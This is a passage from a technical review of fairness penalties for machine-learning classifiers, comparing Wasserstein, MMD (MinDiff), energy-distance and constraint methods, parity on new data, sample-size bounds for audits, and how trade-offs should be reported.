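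The last experiment used more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. ResNet-18, a standard image network, predicted whether annotators had called the person attractive, and the groups were people labelled young and not young. The ratio could reach about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but raising it above 0.8 reduced accuracy substantially. Once λ passed about 0.005, training became unstable. Some runs were fair but inaccurate, and others were both inaccurate and clearly unfair, with a ratio of only 0.3. The useful values of λ lay between 0.0035 and 0.0055, so a developer searching a coarse grid could miss them.

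### MinDiff: an MMD penalty on the scores of negative examples

Prost and colleagues at Google designed MinDiff for systems where a high score harms the person, for example by getting their comment removed as abusive. False positives are the worst errors in such systems, so MinDiff applies the MMD only to the scores of people with label 0. This pushes the groups towards equal false positive rates at every threshold. MinDiff needs group labels for only some of the training data and none at prediction time.

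One experiment compared the MMD penalty with an older penalty on the correlation between score and group. The census network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and each result is an average of 20 runs. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the gap in false positive rates was 12 percentage points. With a large λ, the correlation penalty reduced the gap to 2 points, but accuracy fell to 65%, far below the constant model. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to below 1 point with accuracy above 83%. For small λ the two penalties performed about the same, so comparing whole distributions helped only when the penalty was strong.

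Prost and colleagues then applied MinDiff to two of Google's production systems. The first was a classifier that flags items. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with the MMD penalty. Performance on the main task did not change. The paper gives no ratio for the classifier without a penalty, so the total effect is unknown.

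The second system was a recommender that ranks items by predicted chance of a click. The fairness measure compared how often the system ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one for items inside and outside a subgroup, so the penalty acted on differences between the scores of a clicked and an unclicked item. The correlation penalty had already removed 60% of the gap between the two groups, and the MMD removed 65% of what remained, leaving about 14% of the original. Online experiments found no overall change in the system's performance. These are the strongest results for a distribution penalty outside academic datasets, but the company measured them itself and published only relative figures.

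### The energy distance against Sinkhorn and density-based penalties

Rychener and colleagues summarise the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in one number. They train with many values of λ and plot each model's test accuracy against its unfairness, measured by the Kolmogorov distance. The number is the area of the region of points for which some trained model is both more accurate and fairer. A perfect model would give an area of 1. The table gives areas and training times for small neural networks with three penalties. The density-based penalty, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2020, smooths the scores into density curves before comparing yes rates.

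| Dataset | Energy distance | Sinkhorn | Density-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.823, 7 s | 0.825, 416 s | 0.786, 11 s |
| Communities and crime | 0.829, 8 s | 0.829, 217 s | 0.817, 14 s |
| Census income | 0.842, 150 s | out of memory | 0.769, 141 s |

The energy distance beats the density-based penalty throughout the table, but the areas are hard to interpret without a baseline. A constant model has zero unfairness, so its area equals its accuracy, which is about 0.76 on census income. The density-based penalty's area of 0.769 is barely above that, and the energy distance's area is about a third of the way from the constant model's area to a perfect model's. Xian and colleagues correct for this by measuring only the area above the constant model's accuracy. They also give extra weight to the part of the curve with small gaps.

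Rychener and colleagues also compared linear models, and the energy distance beat the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues on three of four datasets (an area of 0.820 against 0.799 on census income) but lost on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants (0.605 against 0.625). In regression, where the area is computed from the share of variance explained, the energy distance beat two older penalties that compare predictions pair by pair. For linear models on the crime data, its area was 0.517, against 0.503 and 0.357 for the older penalties, and training took 11 seconds, against 168 and 710.

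The comparison was not equally fair to every method. All the classifiers used the same 25 values of λ, from 0.00001 to 10, although the same λ has a different strength under each penalty. The researchers wrote the Sinkhorn version themselves and fixed its smoothing at 0.1. The density-based method used its published or default settings. The curves were also drawn from test-set results. With 25 models per curve, some will look good by chance, and the area is calculated from those models.

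### Constraints, language models and boosted trees

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint. The developer sets a tolerance, and training minimises the prediction loss while keeping the difference between groups within it. In the experiments, the penalty's results depended strongly on its weight λ, and the constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings. Training neural networks on random minibatches violates the assumptions behind all the algorithms reviewed, so none has a convergence guarantee for this problem.

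Their main test used census records from Oklahoma, with white and non-white people as the groups, and constrained the difference in average prediction *loss*. Equal losses do not imply equal yes rates, and parity improved only modestly. On test data, their measure of the disparity in yes rates was 0.098 for ordinary training and ranged from 0.058 to 0.103 for the four constrained algorithms. The algorithm that reached 0.058 had an error of 24.4%, compared with 20.9% for ordinary training. A developer who wants parity would have to constrain a distance between the groups' score distributions.

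Xian and colleagues address language models whose owners do not release the weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). A developer cannot add a penalty to the training of such a model, but can ask it questions. For each person, the developer asks how likely each label is and how likely each group is, given the label. The developer then trains a small model for fairness, using the answers as inputs. This agrees with the finding of Divol and Gaucher that the best group-blind score depends on the expected outcome and on how strongly the features indicate the group.

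The small model was trained in three ways. One used MinDiff with a single hidden layer, another turned the fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification problems, and the third adjusted the predictions after training. The tests covered five datasets and four language models. On the census data, the language model's answers amount to four numbers per person, compared with 97 columns in the processed table and 4,096 numbers in the internal representation of Llama 3.1 8B. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers gave the best trade-offs. As the training set grew, the original table overtook them, and then the internal representations did. Leaving out the questions about the group usually made the trade-off worse, but not on COMPAS, where the language model could barely tell which group a defendant belonged to.

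*OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) applies the squared W2 penalty to gradient-boosted trees, still a standard choice for tabular data. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. To build each tree, the algorithm needs the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to every person's score. For the penalty, the first derivative, given earlier, is 2/n times the gap between a person's score and their partners' average score, where n is the size of the person's group. The second is the constant 2/n.

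Trees complicate the sorting because everyone in the same leaf gets the same score. Shilova and colleagues resolve these ties by computing each person's derivative as if that person's score had risen by a tiny amount. In the earlier example, two people in group A both score 0.4 and their partners in B score 0.3 and 0.7. Raising either score alone pairs that person with 0.7, so both derivatives are −0.3. If the next tree moves both together, the true slope is −0.2, a third of the derivatives' sum. A leaf that contains a fixed share of a group keeps its ties however large the dataset is, although Shilova and colleagues argue that such discrepancies vanish as datasets grow. Their implementation approximates the CDFs, which may reduce the error. They found that their method gave better trade-offs than the alternatives in classification, in regression and with more than two groups.

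### Comparing the penalties under equal tuning

None of these studies compares W1, squared W2, the MMD and the energy distance under equal tuning. Jiang and colleagues compared W1 with constraints on positive prediction rates. Risser and colleagues compared W2 with W1, but used a neural network for W2 and logistic regression for W1. Prost and colleagues compared the MMD with a correlation, and Rychener and colleagues compared the energy distance with Sinkhorn and density-based penalties. A ranking based on these results would mostly reflect differences in models and settings.

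A fair comparison would need a separate range of λ for each penalty, because the penalties' gradients differ in size. In the running example, the derivative with respect to the score of 0.2 in group A is 0.25 for W1, 0.125 for the energy distance, 0.05 for squared W2 and 0.34 for the squared MMD with σ = 0.1. With the same λ, the largest of these is about seven times the smallest. Each range should run from values with no visible effect to values that make the model nearly constant. The network, batches and number of trial runs should be the same for every penalty, and researchers should pick models on validation data. The unfairness measure should not be one of the penalties, since a model trained with W1 will usually look best when unfairness is also measured with W1.

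The partial evidence, such as the near-tie between the energy distance and the Sinkhorn penalty, suggests that the differences between distribution penalties would be small. The choice between a distribution penalty and a penalty on averages has mattered more, as has the choice between a penalty and a repair.

### Parity on new people

A penalty equalises scores on the training data, but whether the scores of new people are also equal depends on how closely the network has fitted that data.

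Large networks can make MinDiff ineffective. A network with enough parameters can learn every training label exactly, and it then gives every training example with label 0 a score near 0. The two groups' scores match, so the penalty is almost zero and its gradient has almost no effect. The network still makes mistakes on new people, possibly more in one group than in the other. In the digit experiment of Risser and colleagues, the unpenalised network classified 100% of the training images in both groups according to their labels, so there were no training errors for a penalty to correct. On the test set, it was right for 92% of one group and 96% of the other.

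If base rates differ, a parity penalty on everyone's scores stays active even when the network fits every training label exactly, because a gap remains between the groups. In the digit experiment the penalty lowered training accuracy to 94% and 96%, and the yes-rate ratio was almost the same on training and test images (0.98 and 0.96). But a flexible network can still reach parity by changing the scores of a few training people it has memorised, which does little for parity among other people. Kong and colleagues' score penalty did worse than a penalty on the representation, and they blamed this kind of overfitting.

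Early stopping, weight decay and smaller networks all limit memorisation. A parity penalty does not use outcomes, so the developer can also limit memorisation by computing the penalty on people whose outcomes are unknown, such as recent applicants, and drawing new people throughout training. This does not work for MinDiff and other penalties that use outcomes.

Kliachkin and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance between the groups on both training and test data:

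| Training method | Distance, training data | Distance, test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.062 | 0.183 | 20.9% |
| Penalty on the accuracy difference | 0.004 | 0.059 | 21.1% |
| Constraint, smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.170 | 22.3% |
| Constraint, switching subgradient | 0.001 | 0.018 | 21.2% |

For every method, the distance was several times larger on test data than on training data. If the distance is calculated on scores between 0 and 1, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.02 in a test set of 1,792 people, which could account for the last row but not for the others. In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, a penalised network met every tolerance on the training data, but the difference for divorced people eventually exceeded the tolerance on the test data.

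**Sample size.** Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how much larger the true distance to the barycentre can be than the measured one. For scores between 0 and 1 and K groups, the excess is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the smallest group has at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{16\,K^2\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

people, and the sample from the barycentre is at least as large. For two groups, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 112,000 people in each group. With 1,000 people per group, the guaranteed ε is 0.53, which is useless for a distance that can't exceed 1.

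The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap between a sample's CDF and the population's. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, it puts the true yes-rate gap within about 9 percentage points of the measured gap at every threshold at once, with 95% probability. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to 3 points. The same margins apply to W1.

Both bounds apply to a test set, because they assume that the scores are independent draws, which is true only if the developer fixed the model before collecting the sample. A bound for training data would have to depend on the model's flexibility, and the formula above has no term for the number of parameters.

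An auditor can test whether the measured distance is larger than chance would produce. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the distance each time, and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. This test works for any of the distances, even in small samples.

Passing a statistical test for differences between groups is weak evidence of parity when the groups are small. With 85 women and 171 men, the usual test on the Kolmogorov distance detects a difference at the 5% level only if the largest observed gap in yes rates exceeds about 18 percentage points, so a model with a true gap of 10 points would usually pass. To show that a model is fair, an auditor should instead choose a tolerable gap and check that the upper end of a confidence interval for the model's gap lies below it. Even at a single known threshold, an 80% chance of detecting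 a 5-point gap requires about 1,300 people from each group when about 30% of people get a yes. If one group is 10% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 13,000 people, so sampling that group more heavily would reduce the total needed.

Parity can also fail when the population changes. W1 between the groups can grow by at most the sum of the W1 distances that their two distributions move. The same holds for the Kolmogorov distance, and so for the largest yes-rate gap.

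W1 between two groups' scores depends on the composition of each group but not on the groups' sizes. The earlier model gives people with a degree a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.4, so parity holds exactly if half of each group has a degree. If the share in group B later falls to 40%, the yes-rate gap at a threshold of 0.6 becomes 10 points, although the model has not changed.

Auditors can measure parity as soon as they have new applicants' scores and groups, but many lenders do not record group membership and would need a separate survey. Equal opportunity is harder to monitor because it depends on outcomes that take years to appear, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

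### Reporting a trade-off

One penalised model is weak evidence about a penalty, because a different λ would have given a different balance between accuracy and parity. A paper should plot the whole curve from the unpenalised model to the constant one, along with the straight line joining those two endpoints. Researchers should choose the points on validation data and report their test results, as Xian and colleagues do. If Jiang and colleagues' tables had included the constant model's error, readers would have seen immediately that three of the four penalised models had stopped predicting anything.

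Studies that report W1 should also report the largest gap in yes-rates between groups across all thresholds, and the gap at the threshold in use if there is one. With more than two groups, the largest distance between any two is more informative than the sum of the distances over all pairs.

Papers should report the error and test-set size for each group, because the W2 penalty on census income left the men's error about the same and more than doubled the women's. Their uncertainty estimates should cover the choice of test people as well as the randomness of training. Jiang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.0001 or less, because every run starts from the same logistic regression. But an error of 25% measured on 330 German credit applicants has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points from sampling alone, which is more than the one-point difference between the repaired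 and unpenalised models.
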